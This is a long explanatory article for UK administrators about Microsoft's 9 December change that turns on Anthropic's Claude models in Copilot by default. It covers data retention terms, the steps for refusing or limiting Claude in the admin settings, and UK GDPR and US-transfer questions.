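Everywan, citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that Anthropic deletes most prompts and answers within 30 days. If Anthropic's automatic classifiers flag a possible breach of its usage policy, it can keep the content for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. For example, if a toxicologist at a drug company had pasted part of an unpublished report into Fable 5 in June 2026, and a classifier had wrongly flagged it as an attempt to make a poison, Anthropic could have kept the passage until June 2028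 and the score until June 2033.

In Copilot, Fable 5 comes under Anthropic's own terms, as all of Claude did in September 2025. Microsoft had ended the last of that arrangement less than six weeks before bringing it back for Fable. Microsoft states in its guidance that, as a result, "the model provider, not Microsoft, controls how data is stored and processed."

Microsoft restricted access more tightly this time. In June it offered Fable 5 in Cowork to members of Frontier, its early-access programme, and in Excel and PowerPoint to a small private test group. itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)* reproduces Microsoft's notice. An administrator had to turn the model on and could restrict it to chosen people, who would see a message saying that the provider keeps their prompts and answers. Microsoft described the model as suitable for evaluation and experiments,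 not for live work.

The December change in the UK will not turn on models of this kind, since Microsoft leaves them off by default in every region. Everywan worries that an administrator could tick the box in 20 seconds to try the model out, and so move the organisation's data to a different contract without anybody else noticing. The organisation would then need to list Anthropic as a processor in its own right in its records and its privacy notice.

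### Microsoft holds back its own staff

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Warren (2026) reported for The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new retention rules. Staff could not select the model in the internal version of GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant, but they could still use every other Claude model because those worked under zero data retention. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* added that Microsoft was worried about employees sharing confidential information with the model.

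Microsoft's customers, meanwhile, already had Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot and in Microsoft Foundry.

A large company's lawyers would normally want to read new terms before staff paste source code into a product, and Warren's report describes a review rather than a final refusal. Customers could also decline the model, as Microsoft had. But Microsoft had agreed to invest in Anthropic and had vetted it as a subprocessor, and it still did not want its own prompts kept for 30 days until its lawyers had looked into the matter. A UK law firm or hospital could reasonably take at least as long over the same decision.

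By the end of June there was also a dispute with the US government over access to Fable and Mythos. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) contrasted this dispute with Microsoft's continued promotion of Claude to businesses. Fable remained in Copilot, and Microsoft added the next version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

### Anthropic offers to let customers hold the data

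According to Metz's Bloomberg story *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged in a report that the 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not adopt the rule. In August, OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

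Many banks and other regulated firms accepted the security argument for the rule, Help Net Security reported, but could not let another company store their data without notifying customers, rewriting contracts and satisfying internal rules on sensitive material. Only people with the right clearance may see some of that material, such as privileged legal advice or reports on the safety of a drug. The firms did not object to reviews of suspicious activity, so long as their own staff carried them out.

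On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system designed to address that objection. The company had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. The first version was due for release on 23 November.

The customer still has to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but in its own storage account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, encrypted with keys it holds. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, stolen passwords, or an AI agent doing damage by itself. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the exchange and decides what to do. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for these models, told Metz that Anthropic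 also gets an alert but cannot open the data.

This answers the main objection but gives the customer more work. Anthropic's staff no longer read anything, so the customer has to employ people who can judge the alerts. A large bank already has such a team, but a 40-person charity probably doesn't, and might prefer to leave the checking to Anthropic or do without the model.

Anthropic also lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention until the new system reaches them, as TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported in September.

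There is no sign yet that either option reaches Copilot. *Covered Models*, a help page that Anthropic updated in November for Fable 5.2, lists where the company's retention rules apply: its own apps and developer platform, the cloud services of Amazon and Google, and Microsoft Foundry. It doesn't list Copilot. The difference between Foundry and Copilot matters because a business that uses Claude through Foundry has its own Azure account, where it could store the data. In Copilot, Microsoft's software sends the requests, and Microsoft would have to build the connection to the customer's storage.

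Anthropic says on the page that "certain products built on Claude" may offer zero retention to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Copilot would fit that description, but Anthropic names no products, and the sentence concerns the temporary concession, not the system in which customers hold the data. In its guidance on preview models, Microsoft still says that the provider stores the data and mentions no alternative. Until one of the companies announces a change, a UK administrator who turns on Fable in Copilot should expect Anthropic to keep the prompts and answers for at least 30 days.

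## November 2026: the UK default is reversed, and what happens in each organisation

On 5 November, Lamanna promised European processing for Claude in a post that gave no sign that Microsoft would switch Claude on for anyone. Lamanna described the setting as "disabled by default in the EU and EFTA" and said administrators could enable it for everyone or for chosen people. Organisations already using Claude would not need to do anything, because Microsoft would move their processing into the EU Data Boundary once it was ready. Lamanna promised more details nearer the time and did not mention the UK.

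By 14 November, Topedia Blog was telling administrators in the EU and EFTA that Microsoft would reverse the default and enable Claude on Wednesday 9 December in any tenant where nobody had changed the setting. Three days later, erik365.blog gave the same date and linked to Microsoft's notice, MC1546438. Lamanna's post was accurate when it was published, since the setting was off and stayed off for the rest of the month. But readers in the EU and EFTA could easily have concluded from it that the setting would stay off if they did nothing.

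On 10 and 11 November, between Lamanna's post and these guides, the press reported that the same date applied to UK organisations, with no move to process their data closer to the UK. According to Constantin, Anthropic will continue to process it in the United States.

The first press reports gave UK administrators about four weeks' warning. Microsoft gave them roughly the same notice in April for the apps-only setting, and about half as much in July for the models that OpenAI runs. Neither Microsoft nor the press appears to have reported any change to the UK plan since 11 November.

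The EU, unlike the UK, is due to get local processing for Claude, but it may not arrive at the same time as the new default. Microsoft has fixed the date for the default, while Topedia Blog says only that the processing will move "starting in December", and Lamanna promised it by the end of the year. A Dutch company could have Claude switched on by default on 9 December and then wait some days for European processing.

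### Why Microsoft is changing the UK default

Microsoft is changing the UK default, reportedly because the EU Data Boundary does not cover the UK. Constantin takes this reason from The Register and does not quote Microsoft as giving it.

The UK is getting Claude without regional processing because Microsoft never made UK customers the promise it made to customers in the EU and EFTA. To avoid undermining that promise, Microsoft had to arrange European processing before it switched Claude on there.

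But the reason cannot explain why the default is changing now, because the UK was also outside the boundary in January, when Microsoft left Claude off there. If the obstacle then was Anthropic's processing in the United States, as Office 365 for IT Pros thought, Microsoft is now removing that obstacle in Germany and Norway but not in the UK, yet it is changing the default in all three countries.

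The position of the EU and EFTA has changed since January. Microsoft has treated the EU, EFTA and the UK as one group for Claude's defaults since December 2025. Once it could enable Claude in the EU and EFTA, it most likely moved the whole group together rather than keep a separate rule for the UK. The shared date supports this inference, as does the decision to retire the apps-only setting everywhere on the same day. Microsoft may also have had other motives, such as getting more people to use the features that depend on Claude.

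After the change, a company in London will have the same default as one in Sydney or Tokyo.

A November post on Topedia Blog, one of the specialist guides, could mislead UK administrators into thinking Claude has been on all year. It says Microsoft enabled Claude in January for tenants outside the EU and EFTA, which would include the UK. But in January Topedia itself listed the UK among the exceptions, as did Microsoft's guidance at the time.

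### The rule for each setting

Most of the published detail comes from MC1546438, which Microsoft wrote for tenants in the EU and EFTA. Constantin confirms the main rule for the UK and the end of the apps-only setting, but does not cover the other cases.

| Setting before 9 December | Setting afterwards | How firm this is for the UK |
|---|---|---|
| No choice made | Claude on for all users | Constantin reports that Claude comes on; "all users" is the EU wording |
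| "No users" | Stays off | Stated for the EU; implied for the UK, where the change is for organisations that have not chosen |
| Microsoft 365 apps only | Claude on for all users | Constantin confirms that the option is going; the move to "All users" is stated only for the EU |
| "Specific users and groups" | Same people keep access | Stated for the EU; implied for the UK |
| "All users" | No change | Stated for the EU; implied for the UK |

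The rules for the UK are probably the same throughout, because Microsoft is using the same date and retiring the same option. An administrator can check this in the organisation's Message Center notice.

"No choice made" and "No users" are harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. In April Microsoft replaced an on/off switch with a choice of which users get access. Tenants where Claude was disabled moved to "No users", according to Topedia Blog's *Granular access control for third-party AI model providers in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Everywan, using Microsoft's guidance of 22 July, lists "No users" as the ordinary default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. So a UK administrator may see "No users" even though nobody in the organisation chose it.

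Microsoft presumably does not count that as a refusal. If it did, the December change would not apply to most of the organisations it is meant for. Topedia Blog also lists "no selection is made" and "explicitly disabled" as separate cases with opposite results. Microsoft made the same distinction in July, when the setting for the models that OpenAI runs was already off but only choosing "No users" would keep it off.

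Microsoft therefore probably does not count an administrator as having made a choice if they opened the page in January, saw that Claude was off and closed the page. The same probably applies to an organisation that accepted Anthropic's own terms in autumn 2025 and never opted in again.

The rules also leave a gap for UK administrators who turned off the apps-only setting in the spring, when Microsoft warned them that Claude was coming to Excel and PowerPoint. The general setting was already off, so they had good reason to think they had refused Claude altogether. But Microsoft says that changing the apps-only setting does not alter the general one. The specialists do not say whether Microsoft will treat the spring refusal as a choice, so it would be safer for these administrators to select "No users" now.

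According to erik365.blog, Microsoft will move organisations with the apps-only setting to "All users" unless they pick something else first. This rule is the most likely to annoy people, because an administrator may have chosen apps-only to allow Claude in spreadsheets and slides but nowhere else. Microsoft leaves the administrator's choice alone in every other case.

### Four organisations on 9 December

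Take four invented organisations, all with ordinary commercial tenants and paid Copilot licences, and suppose that the EU rules apply in the UK.

**A furniture maker in Nottingham** has never chosen a setting for Claude. Its IT manager checked in January, found it off and was content with that. On 9 December Microsoft switches Claude on for everyone with a paid licence. Little may look different on the first morning. If a buyer asks Copilot to compare three timber suppliers' prices in Excel, an OpenAI model may well answer, since Microsoft made one its preferred model there in July. But the buyer can now select Claude, and Copilot may select it if the choice is left on automatic. If Claude is used, the passages from the suppliers' quotes would go to Anthropic.

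**A firm of solicitors in Norwich** selected "No users" in May, after its partners discussed client confidentiality, so Claude stays off. The firm still cannot use any feature that Microsoft runs only on Claude. Its OpenAI models are unaffected.

**A chain of estate agents in Swansea** has the apps-only setting, which Microsoft turned on by default in May. Staff have probably been using Claude in Excel and PowerPoint since then, perhaps without noticing. On 9 December they will also get it in Copilot Chat, Researcher and the rest of Copilot. The owner can no longer keep the current arrangement, because the new options let an administrator choose which people may use Claude, but not in which apps. The chain can select "No users" and lose Claude in Excel as well, or give it to a few people, who will then have it throughout Copilot.

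**A further education college in Glasgow** gave Claude to a group of 40 administrative staff in the summer. The same 40 people keep it and nobody else gains it. The college still has to watch who joins the group, because a new starter added by the personnel office in January would get Claude without any further decision by the IT department.

An organisation already on "All users" would notice no change. A similar organisation in Dublin would have its data processing moved into the EU Data Boundary, while one in Belfast would still have its data sent to the United States.

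### Where people may come across Claude

The five products that Constantin lists cover more of the working day than their names suggest. Copilot itself includes Copilot Chat and Cowork, and Copilot in the Microsoft 365 apps includes the menus where users choose a model for editing. Microsoft's April notice, *Choose your AI model when editing presentations in PowerPoint* (2026), describes the PowerPoint menu, which offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Excel offers a similar choice.

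Cowork probably has the widest reach. Microsoft says it carries out tasks across Outlook, Teams, Word, Excel, SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage for people's own work files. A single request to prepare for a meeting could involve emails, chat messages and several documents. Microsoft's list also includes SharePoint's AI features, and Lamanna adds Copilot Code, which Constantin does not mention.

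In Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent chooses its model, so switching Claude on for the tenant does not by itself move an existing agent from an OpenAI model to Claude. If a council's staff built a parking-permit agent on an OpenAI model in October, it should still be on that model in December unless one of them changes it. The people who use the agent may never see a menu of models, so they depend on whoever built it to tell them which model it uses.

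Elsewhere, the best sign that Claude is in use is Copilot's on-screen label, which Microsoft said in early 2026 would appear on the web, on the desktop and on phones. Employees can check the label before relying on an answer, but it is less useful for establishing months later which model handled a document. The audit records that Office 365 for IT Pros tested in 2025 did not name the model, so an organisation that may need this information should run a request through Claude and check whether its own records now include it.

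Researcher can use two companies' models on one report, so Claude may have contributed to the final version even if an employee chose an OpenAI model for the first draft. Microsoft does not explain in its overview how it labels a report that two models worked on.

The December change does not affect the separate setting for models with data retention, as Topedia Blog confirms for the EU and Constantin for the UK. An organisation moved to "All users" on 9 December will therefore get models such as Sonnet and Opus, but not Fable or Mythos.

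These models can still be on in a tenant where an administrator enabled them earlier. Everywan advises organisations to check that nobody turned them on months ago to try them out. Anyone reviewing the main setting this week can check this one at the same time.

### How to refuse or limit Claude before the date

The work takes a few minutes for someone with the right permissions. Microsoft's more recent instructions call for the AI Administrator role. Everywan says that a Global Administrator, who has the widest powers in a tenant, can also make the change. The steps are:

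1. Sign in to the Microsoft 365 admin center.
2. Open "Copilot", then "Settings", then "View all".
3. Select "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors" and find Anthropic.
4. Choose "No users" to refuse Claude, or "Specific users and groups" to limit it.
5. Save the choice, then return later to check that it is still there.

A tenant that already shows "No users" is awkward to handle if no one remembers choosing that setting. If the administrator cannot save the same option again, one solution is to give Claude to a single test account, save, then switch back to "No users" and save again. This should record a definite choice, though Microsoft has not published instructions for this situation. The administrator should also check the setting again on 9 December.

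Leaving these settings until the last evening would be unwise. Topedia Blog found in April that changes to them could take several hours, although the admin center gave a figure of 15 minutes. The published accounts of the December change also don't give a time of day. Tuesday 8 December is therefore the last sensible day to change the settings, and Monday would be safer.

An organisation can limit Claude to selected users and groups. Microsoft's *Admins will be able to enable third‑party model providers* (2026), the notice that introduced this control, allows up to 999 users and groups in any combination. Groups can contain other groups, so even a very large employer can stay within the limit. A university could give Claude to its finance and estates departments with two entries, however many people work in them.

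The control applies to all of Anthropic's models together, so an administrator cannot, for example, allow Sonnet and refuse Opus. When Microsoft adds another ordinary Claude model to Copilot, people who already have access to Claude should expect to get that one too. An organisation that approves each model separately before its staff use it cannot enforce those decisions model by model with this setting.

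Microsoft also applies the choice of users in Copilot Studio and Power Platform, so an agent built on Claude may stop working properly for people outside the permitted group. Where an administrator has refused Claude altogether, Topedia Blog's screenshots from April show a notice in the Power Platform admin center that Anthropic's models are unavailable, even to agents already set up to use them. A company that tried Claude in a stock-checking agent over the summer should move that agent to another model before selecting "No users".

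Conversely, an organisation may be happy for staff to use Claude in Copilot but not want it in agents, which one person can build and many people can then use for months. Microsoft's guidance from early 2026 describes further controls for Claude in Copilot Studio, found in the Power Platform admin center. An administrator relying on these controls should check their settings after 9 December, because Microsoft's published rules for that day concern the main setting.

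### Changing the setting afterwards

An organisation that misses the date can still turn Claude off or limit it later, on the same page and with the same options. The change may again take several hours to reach everyone, and it does not affect requests that Anthropic has already processed.

Waiting also makes Claude harder to refuse. Before the date, nobody in the Nottingham furniture firm is used to it. By February, a sales team may have built its weekly report around Cowork or an agent that uses Claude, and an administrator who switches Claude off will have to deal with the team's complaints and find a replacement. An undecided firm can avoid this by selecting "No users" now and enabling Claude later if it wants to.

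Everywan recommends that organisations, whichever option they pick, record the setting, the date and the name of the person who decided. The admin center page shows only the current setting, so an auditor cannot use a screenshot of it to check what the setting was the week before. After 9 December, the record will be especially useful to an organisation on "All users", because it will show whether the organisation chose Claude or Microsoft enabled it for them.

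## Where UK data goes when Claude answers, and what UK law asks

A solicitor in Leeds has 30 emails from a client who has fallen out with a business partner, and asks Copilot to summarise them with Claude. The firm has an ordinary UK tenant, and the model is one that works under Microsoft's contract, such as Sonnet or Opus. The request goes through six steps:

1. Copilot looks for the emails. It searches what the solicitor has permission to open, through a service that Microsoft calls Microsoft Graph. The originals stay in the mailbox. In its contract terms of November 2022, Microsoft promised to store UK tenants' mailboxes only in the UK.
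2. Copilot puts the request and the relevant text into a prompt. In its guidance on Anthropic, Microsoft does not document how much of each email it includes or whether it removes names. The firm should assume that Anthropic receives the client's words as the client wrote them.
3. Copilot sends the prompt out of Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers at Amazon or Google, which in June were still mainly in the United States, according to Berry. Microsoft does not document which data centre handles a given request.
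4. Claude writes the summary. Anthropic may not use the text for anything else, including training, but in the same guidance Microsoft does not say how long Anthropic keeps it.
5. The summary comes back to Microsoft, where Copilot runs security, compliance and privacy checks on it. Copilot may also search the firm's data again at this point, according to Microsoft, which does not say whether the results can go to Anthropic in a further prompt.
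6. Copilot shows the summary and saves the exchange. The solicitor can find it in the chat history and delete it there.

The gap in step 4 matters most. Two earlier statements suggest that Anthropic keeps little or no data. In April Microsoft told administrators that it would store no customer data outside the EU Data Boundary when Claude worked in Excel and PowerPoint, and in June The Verge reported that the ordinary Claude models in GitHub Copilot ran under zero data retention. Neither statement covers the whole of Microsoft Copilot, so a firm that needs a definite answer should get one from Microsoft in writing.

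After Claude answers, the firm has a full copy of the exchange in its own tenant. Microsoft stores the prompt, the answer and the citations "at rest in the relevant Local Region Geography", and the UK is on its list of countries with a storage commitment. Firms with offices abroad may use Multi-Geo, a paid Microsoft add-on that keeps each user's data in a chosen country. Microsoft then stores the exchange in the country chosen for the person who asked. If a colleague in Toronto asks Copilot to rewrite a paragraph of a document kept in Leeds, the document stays in the UK while Microsoft stores the paragraph and the suggested rewrites in Canada.

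Administrators can look up their data's location in the admin center, but that tells them only about storage.

Microsoft says its audit records can include prompts, answers and the content Copilot referred to, and each organisation's retention policies determine how long the records are kept. If the client later asks which emails Copilot read, the firm can probably find out. It may be harder to establish whether Claude or an OpenAI model read them, because of the gap that Office 365 for IT Pros found in 2025.

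In training material on how Copilot protects business data, Microsoft says the prompt, the retrieved data and the answer remain "within the Microsoft 365 service boundary" unless an administrator chooses to let data out, for example to search the web. Some organisations approved Copilot on that understanding, but it is not accurate for requests to Claude. Any policy or risk assessment that repeats Microsoft's description needs correcting.

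Microsoft has begun hosting Claude on Azure for businesses that build their own software in Foundry, so Copilot's requests may one day stay on Microsoft's computers. That alone would not keep them in the UK. Verdict's *Claude models launch in Microsoft Foundry with full Azure integration* lists the available locations as a global zone and a US zone, and Anthropic still operates the model in both.

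### The promise to process Copilot data in the UK

In November 2025, Microsoft announced an in-country processing option for the UK and three other countries, with plans to extend it to eleven more in 2026. Microsoft designed it particularly for governments and highly regulated industries. Many of these customers already stored their data in their own country, and the model would now run there too.

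Microsoft promised to keep processing in the country "under normal operations". It does not define that phrase in the announcement, but the wording presumably allows for outages. Claude had been in Copilot for about two months when Microsoft announced this, and Microsoft excluded it from the promise from the start, so Microsoft will not be breaking the promise on 9 December.

The change can still affect a customer who relied on Microsoft's offer of in-country processing. Suppose a building society in Bradford took up the offer in January 2026 and told its board that Copilot processes staff requests in the UK. That was accurate enough with Claude off. If the society does nothing before 9 December, Microsoft will presumably switch Claude on as it will for other UK tenants, since the published rules contain no exemption for customers with in-country processing. Some requests will then go to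 the United States, while Microsoft will still process the rest in the UK as promised.

The society can restore the earlier position by selecting "No users" for Anthropic. To solve the whole problem, it also has to do the same for OpenAI as a subprocessor.

### Who is responsible under the UK GDPR

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. It applies to personal data, meaning information about identifiable living people. It usually doesn't cover a spreadsheet of timber prices, but the Leeds client's emails contain personal data about the client, the business partner and anyone else they mention.

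The law firm is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the data. Microsoft is its processor and handles the data on the firm's behalf. Anthropic is a further processor that Microsoft has brought in. Most of the duties fall on the controller, even if it had little to do with choosing Anthropic.

Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that give sufficient guarantees of protection, and it must have a contract with them. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor. The authorisation can be general, as it is in Microsoft's contract, but the processor must then tell the controller about any intended addition or replacement so that the controller can object. The processor must also impose the same data protection obligations on any processor it engages. If Anthropic fails to meet them, Microsoft is fully liable to the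 law firm.

Some Copilot customers are processors themselves. A payroll bureau that pastes its clients' staff lists into Copilot is acting for those clients, so it needs their authorisation for the other companies that process the data. Depending on its contracts, the bureau may have to tell every client about Anthropic and wait for objections before it lets Claude handle their data. The four weeks between the first press reports and 9 December leave little time for this.

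### Notice and the right to object

Article 28 sets no notice period, so the period comes from Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum. When Anthropic joined, the addendum required six months' notice for subprocessors that would handle Customer Data, which is roughly everything customers put into the service. For other personal data the period was 30 days, according to Microsoft's requirements for suppliers.

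On 22 May 2026 Microsoft changed this for AI. Under the new clause, which PPC Land quotes, Microsoft gives 30 days' notice of a subprocessor that supports AI functions and lets customers disable it "until at least 6 months after notice". Six months is therefore a minimum, and Microsoft can let customers refuse for longer, as it is doing with Claude, although PPC Land takes the clause to mean that the option ends after six months. Microsoft (2026) has since issued a November edition of the addendum, so an organisation should check the clause there before relying on it.

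Microsoft announced Anthropic as a subprocessor on 8 December 2025, a year and a day before the UK default is due to change, so even the old six-month notice period has passed. Turning on an existing subprocessor is probably not the "addition" of one under Article 28, so the notice clause is of little help to a UK customer this month. That reading is rather formal, since a customer with Claude switched off had little reason to object a year ago.

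The addendum also contains a stronger remedy. A customer who does not accept a new subprocessor can end the affected subscription without penalty by giving written notice before the notice period ends. PPC Land points out that this could mean losing email, Teams and file storage along with Copilot, because ending one product in a suite ends the whole suite. The "No users" setting lets a customer refuse Claude and keep those services. After the guaranteed six months, though, a customer who wants to keep refusing Claude seems to depend on Microsoft continuing to offer the setting.

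Article 28 also allows a processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad. Microsoft's addendum counts the product documentation and the customer's configuration among those instructions. Microsoft can therefore argue that a customer who leaves the setting alone has instructed it to apply the documented default. This is a reasonable reading of the contract, but it is odd to treat a setting that Microsoft changed as the customer's instruction. A firm can remove the doubt by selecting an option itself, whichever it prefers.

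### Impact assessments, records and privacy notices

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, particularly where it involves new technology. The controller has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and explain how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead.

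A florist who uses Copilot to write adverts probably doesn't reach that threshold for an assessment, while a law firm that uses it on details of clients' disputes, health and criminal allegations probably does. An organisation that already has an assessment must review it when the risk changes. An assessment from 2024 would have described OpenAI models running on Microsoft's own cloud. Claude adds another company and, for customers with in-country processing, another country.

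Microsoft's template for public bodies, *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025), says that customers remain responsible for their own data protection impact assessments and must adapt the template's text to how they have configured Copilot.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has had to assess Copilot for use by its own staff. Its draft assessment (ICO, 2024) runs to 169 pages, including guidance notes. The form requires a clear owner for any remaining risk, and a service director at the ICO has to sign off the plans. Few small firms could match that, and the law does not expect them to, but they can still copy the practice of naming a person to accept the risk. The draft predates Claude's arrival in Copilot, so it does not show what the regulator thinks of the December change.

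Using Claude may also affect two routine documents, the record of processing and the privacy notice. Article 30 requires controllers to keep a record of their processing, including the kinds of recipients and any transfers to other countries. Organisations with fewer than 250 staff are exempt for some occasional, low-risk processing, though daily use of Copilot is hard to call occasional. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation's privacy notice has to tell people who receives their data, at least by category, and whether it goes abroad. A notice that already mentions "IT suppliers, including some in the United States" may need no change, but one that says data is used only in the UK will be wrong once a client email reaches Claude.

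Oliver Schmidt-Prietz, a data protection lawyer quoted by PPC Land, says such documents fall out of date because companies now add AI suppliers on a 30-day cycle, while many customers review their suppliers once a year. He suggests deciding in advance who reads Microsoft's notices, who can accept or refuse a new AI supplier, and whether the business could really switch the feature off.

### The legal routes to the United States

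Objections to processing data in the United States often treat three separate questions as one: whether the transfer is lawful, whether it breaks the customer's own promises, and whether US authorities could demand the data. A lawful transfer can still put a firm in breach of a contract with its client.

UK law permits transfers of personal data abroad by one of three routes. The first is available if the government has approved the destination by regulations. If it hasn't, the sender can use safeguards such as a standard contract. If neither route is available, the law allows narrow exceptions, such as for a transfer necessary for a legal claim, but these are a poor basis for a service that people use all day.

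The government's approval for the United States, known as the UK-US data bridge, took effect on 12 October 2023. It covers only American companies that certify each year that they follow the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a set of privacy principles that US regulators can enforce, and that also sign up to the framework's UK Extension. The US Department of Commerce publishes a list of participants. If a company is listed with the UK Extension, British organisations can send it personal data without a special contract for the transfer. They should label certain categories of data as sensitive, including criminal records, because the framework does not automatically treat these as the UK GDPR does. The Leeds emails could well contain such data.

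When sending data to a company outside the bridge, the sender usually relies on one of two standard contracts issued by the ICO as a safeguard: the International Data Transfer Agreement, or an addendum that adapts the EU's standard clauses for the UK. The recipient promises to protect the data roughly as UK law would. A contract cannot bind the government of the recipient's country, so the sender must also consider whether the data would be safe there in practice.

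The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the standard for that judgement, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. Previously, protection abroad had to be essentially equivalent to protection at home, a test that came from the EU's highest court. Now the sender must conclude, "acting reasonably and proportionately", that the standard of protection after the transfer would be "not materially lower" than under UK law. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, including the nature and amount of the data. A hospital sending thousands of patient letters must check the protection more thoroughly than a florist sending a supplier's phone number. Ministers apply a similar test when they approve a whole country.

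The new wording gives senders more leeway, but how much won't be clear until regulators and courts have applied it. It makes little difference to transfers that the data bridge already covers.

### Which route covers Anthropic

In its guidance on Anthropic as a subprocessor, Microsoft mentions contractual safeguards and "appropriate technical and organizational measures", but does not name a transfer route. There are three plausible ones:

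- Anthropic may be on the Department of Commerce's list with the UK Extension. A customer can check this in a few minutes, and should make sure that the entry is active and covers the right kind of data.
- Microsoft may have signed one of the UK standard contracts with Anthropic and applied the new test. Recent editions of its addendum put transfers out of the UK under the ICO's addendum to the EU clauses.
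- Microsoft Corporation has itself certified under the framework, including the UK Extension. A certified company may pass data to a subcontractor that is not on the list, provided a contract requires the same level of protection. Data could therefore reach Microsoft in the United States through the bridge and go on to Anthropic under contract.

The company that starts a transfer is normally responsible for having a legal route for it. Here, that is Microsoft, because the law firm sends nothing directly to Anthropic. The firm must still satisfy itself that Microsoft offers sufficient guarantees, and Article 28 entitles it to the information it needs to show that the arrangement complies. It can ask Microsoft which route applies and keep the answer with its records.

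The transfer is probably lawful. Microsoft has had Anthropic under contract since January, and it has several legal routes for the transfer, so going ahead without one would be a large and unnecessary risk. But a controller has to be able to demonstrate compliance, and assuming that Microsoft has dealt with the issue does little to show that.

The data bridge is also vulnerable because it relies on limits that President Biden placed on US intelligence agencies by executive order in 2022, which a later president could withdraw. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps oversee those limits, and left it without a quorum. The EU's General Court nevertheless upheld the European framework that September. An organisation that depends on the bridge should know whether a standard contract would cover its data transfers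 if the bridge ended. This will matter less for customers in the EU and EFTA once Microsoft processes their Claude requests in Europe.

### Promises to clients and customers

The Leeds firm has duties that go beyond data protection law. Professional rules require solicitors to keep their clients' affairs confidential, and many clients add their own terms. A bank might require its lawyers to keep all its information in the UK, to get consent before using a new subcontractor, or to keep its documents away from AI.

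The data bridge makes a transfer of personal data lawful, but it is no defence to a breach of those terms. The bank objects because the firm agreed not to make the transfer. Contractual promises can also cover material outside the UK GDPR, such as the price in a planned takeover. In its guide for UK and EU customers, Jersey Finance gives the example of a UK legal team that analyses draft contracts in Researcher with Claude. It says whether that is acceptable depends on internal policies, sector rules and any commitments to clients about where data stays.

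If an organisation has promised that "we store your data in the UK", that probably remains true with Claude switched on, because the mailbox and the chat history stay there. But a single request to Claude breaks a promise that "we store and process your data in the UK". Many organisations wrote such sentences into tenders and privacy notices years ago, when the difference between storing and processing seemed technical, and the administrator who controls the Claude setting may never have seen them.

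Berry's advice to disable Claude until any doubts are settled suits an organisation with many contracts, which can turn Claude off in minutes but may need weeks to read the contracts. Its review should go back to May, because staff may have been sending client data to Anthropic from Excel and PowerPoint since then if the apps-only setting was on.

If an organisation has promised a client something that conflicts with using Claude, it can ask the client to agree to the change or limit Claude to staff who never handle that client's work. The second option is hard to apply in a small firm where everyone works for every client.

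### What US authorities could demand

US authorities could demand data that Microsoft stored in Europe long before Claude came to Copilot. In December 2013 a court in New York issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. While the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018. Under the act, a communications or cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

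Microsoft remains subject to that law even when it processes data in-country. Anton Carniaux, a senior lawyer at Microsoft's French subsidiary, acknowledged this under oath to a French Senate inquiry in June 2025. He said Microsoft could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement, but added that this had never happened. British customers have no stronger guarantee than French ones.

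Separately, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a temporary law that Congress has repeatedly renewed, has allowed US intelligence agencies to require American providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. Microsoft was already subject to this law before Copilot used Claude. The 2022 executive order that supports the data bridge limits such collection to what is necessary and proportionate. People in the UK can complain to a special US review court, though they would rarely know they had grounds to.

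Under its addendum, PPC Land reports, Microsoft promises to disclose customers' data to law enforcement only when the law requires it. It will first try to refer the authority to the customer, and it will tell the customer about a demand unless the law forbids that.

Using Claude adds to this exposure because Anthropic becomes another American company that could receive an order. Amazon or Google, whose data centres Anthropic uses, may be in a similar position. The text is also physically in the United States during processing, which makes it easier for US authorities to reach. Encryption protects the prompt from eavesdroppers in transit, but Anthropic has to decrypt it before Claude can process it.

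How much this adds depends largely on how long Anthropic keeps the text. If Anthropic discards the Leeds emails once Claude has answered, it would have nothing to hand over under a court order the next day. Microsoft would still have the whole mailbox and probably the chat history, so an investigator who wanted the client's emails would do much better to go to Microsoft. But for models with data retention, Anthropic holds its own copy, outside Microsoft's contract.

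If a client objects to American access, the firm can turn Claude off and truthfully say that Anthropic will not receive the client's emails through Copilot. But the firm still keeps those emails with Microsoft, so it cannot say that they are beyond the reach of a US court.

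## The case for and against enabling Claude without asking

UK administrators who want Claude in Copilot can already turn it on. The dispute over the 9 December change is therefore about whether Microsoft may turn it on for organisations that have never made a choice.

### Microsoft's case

Microsoft's main argument is choice. "Your work is not limited by one brand of models," Spataro wrote in March, as quoted in Verdict's *Microsoft and Anthropic partner to advance Copilot AI agents*. He said Copilot would pick the right model for each job, regardless of who built it. Lamanna argued in November that the best model for a task can change, and that customers should be able to switch to it without leaving Copilot.

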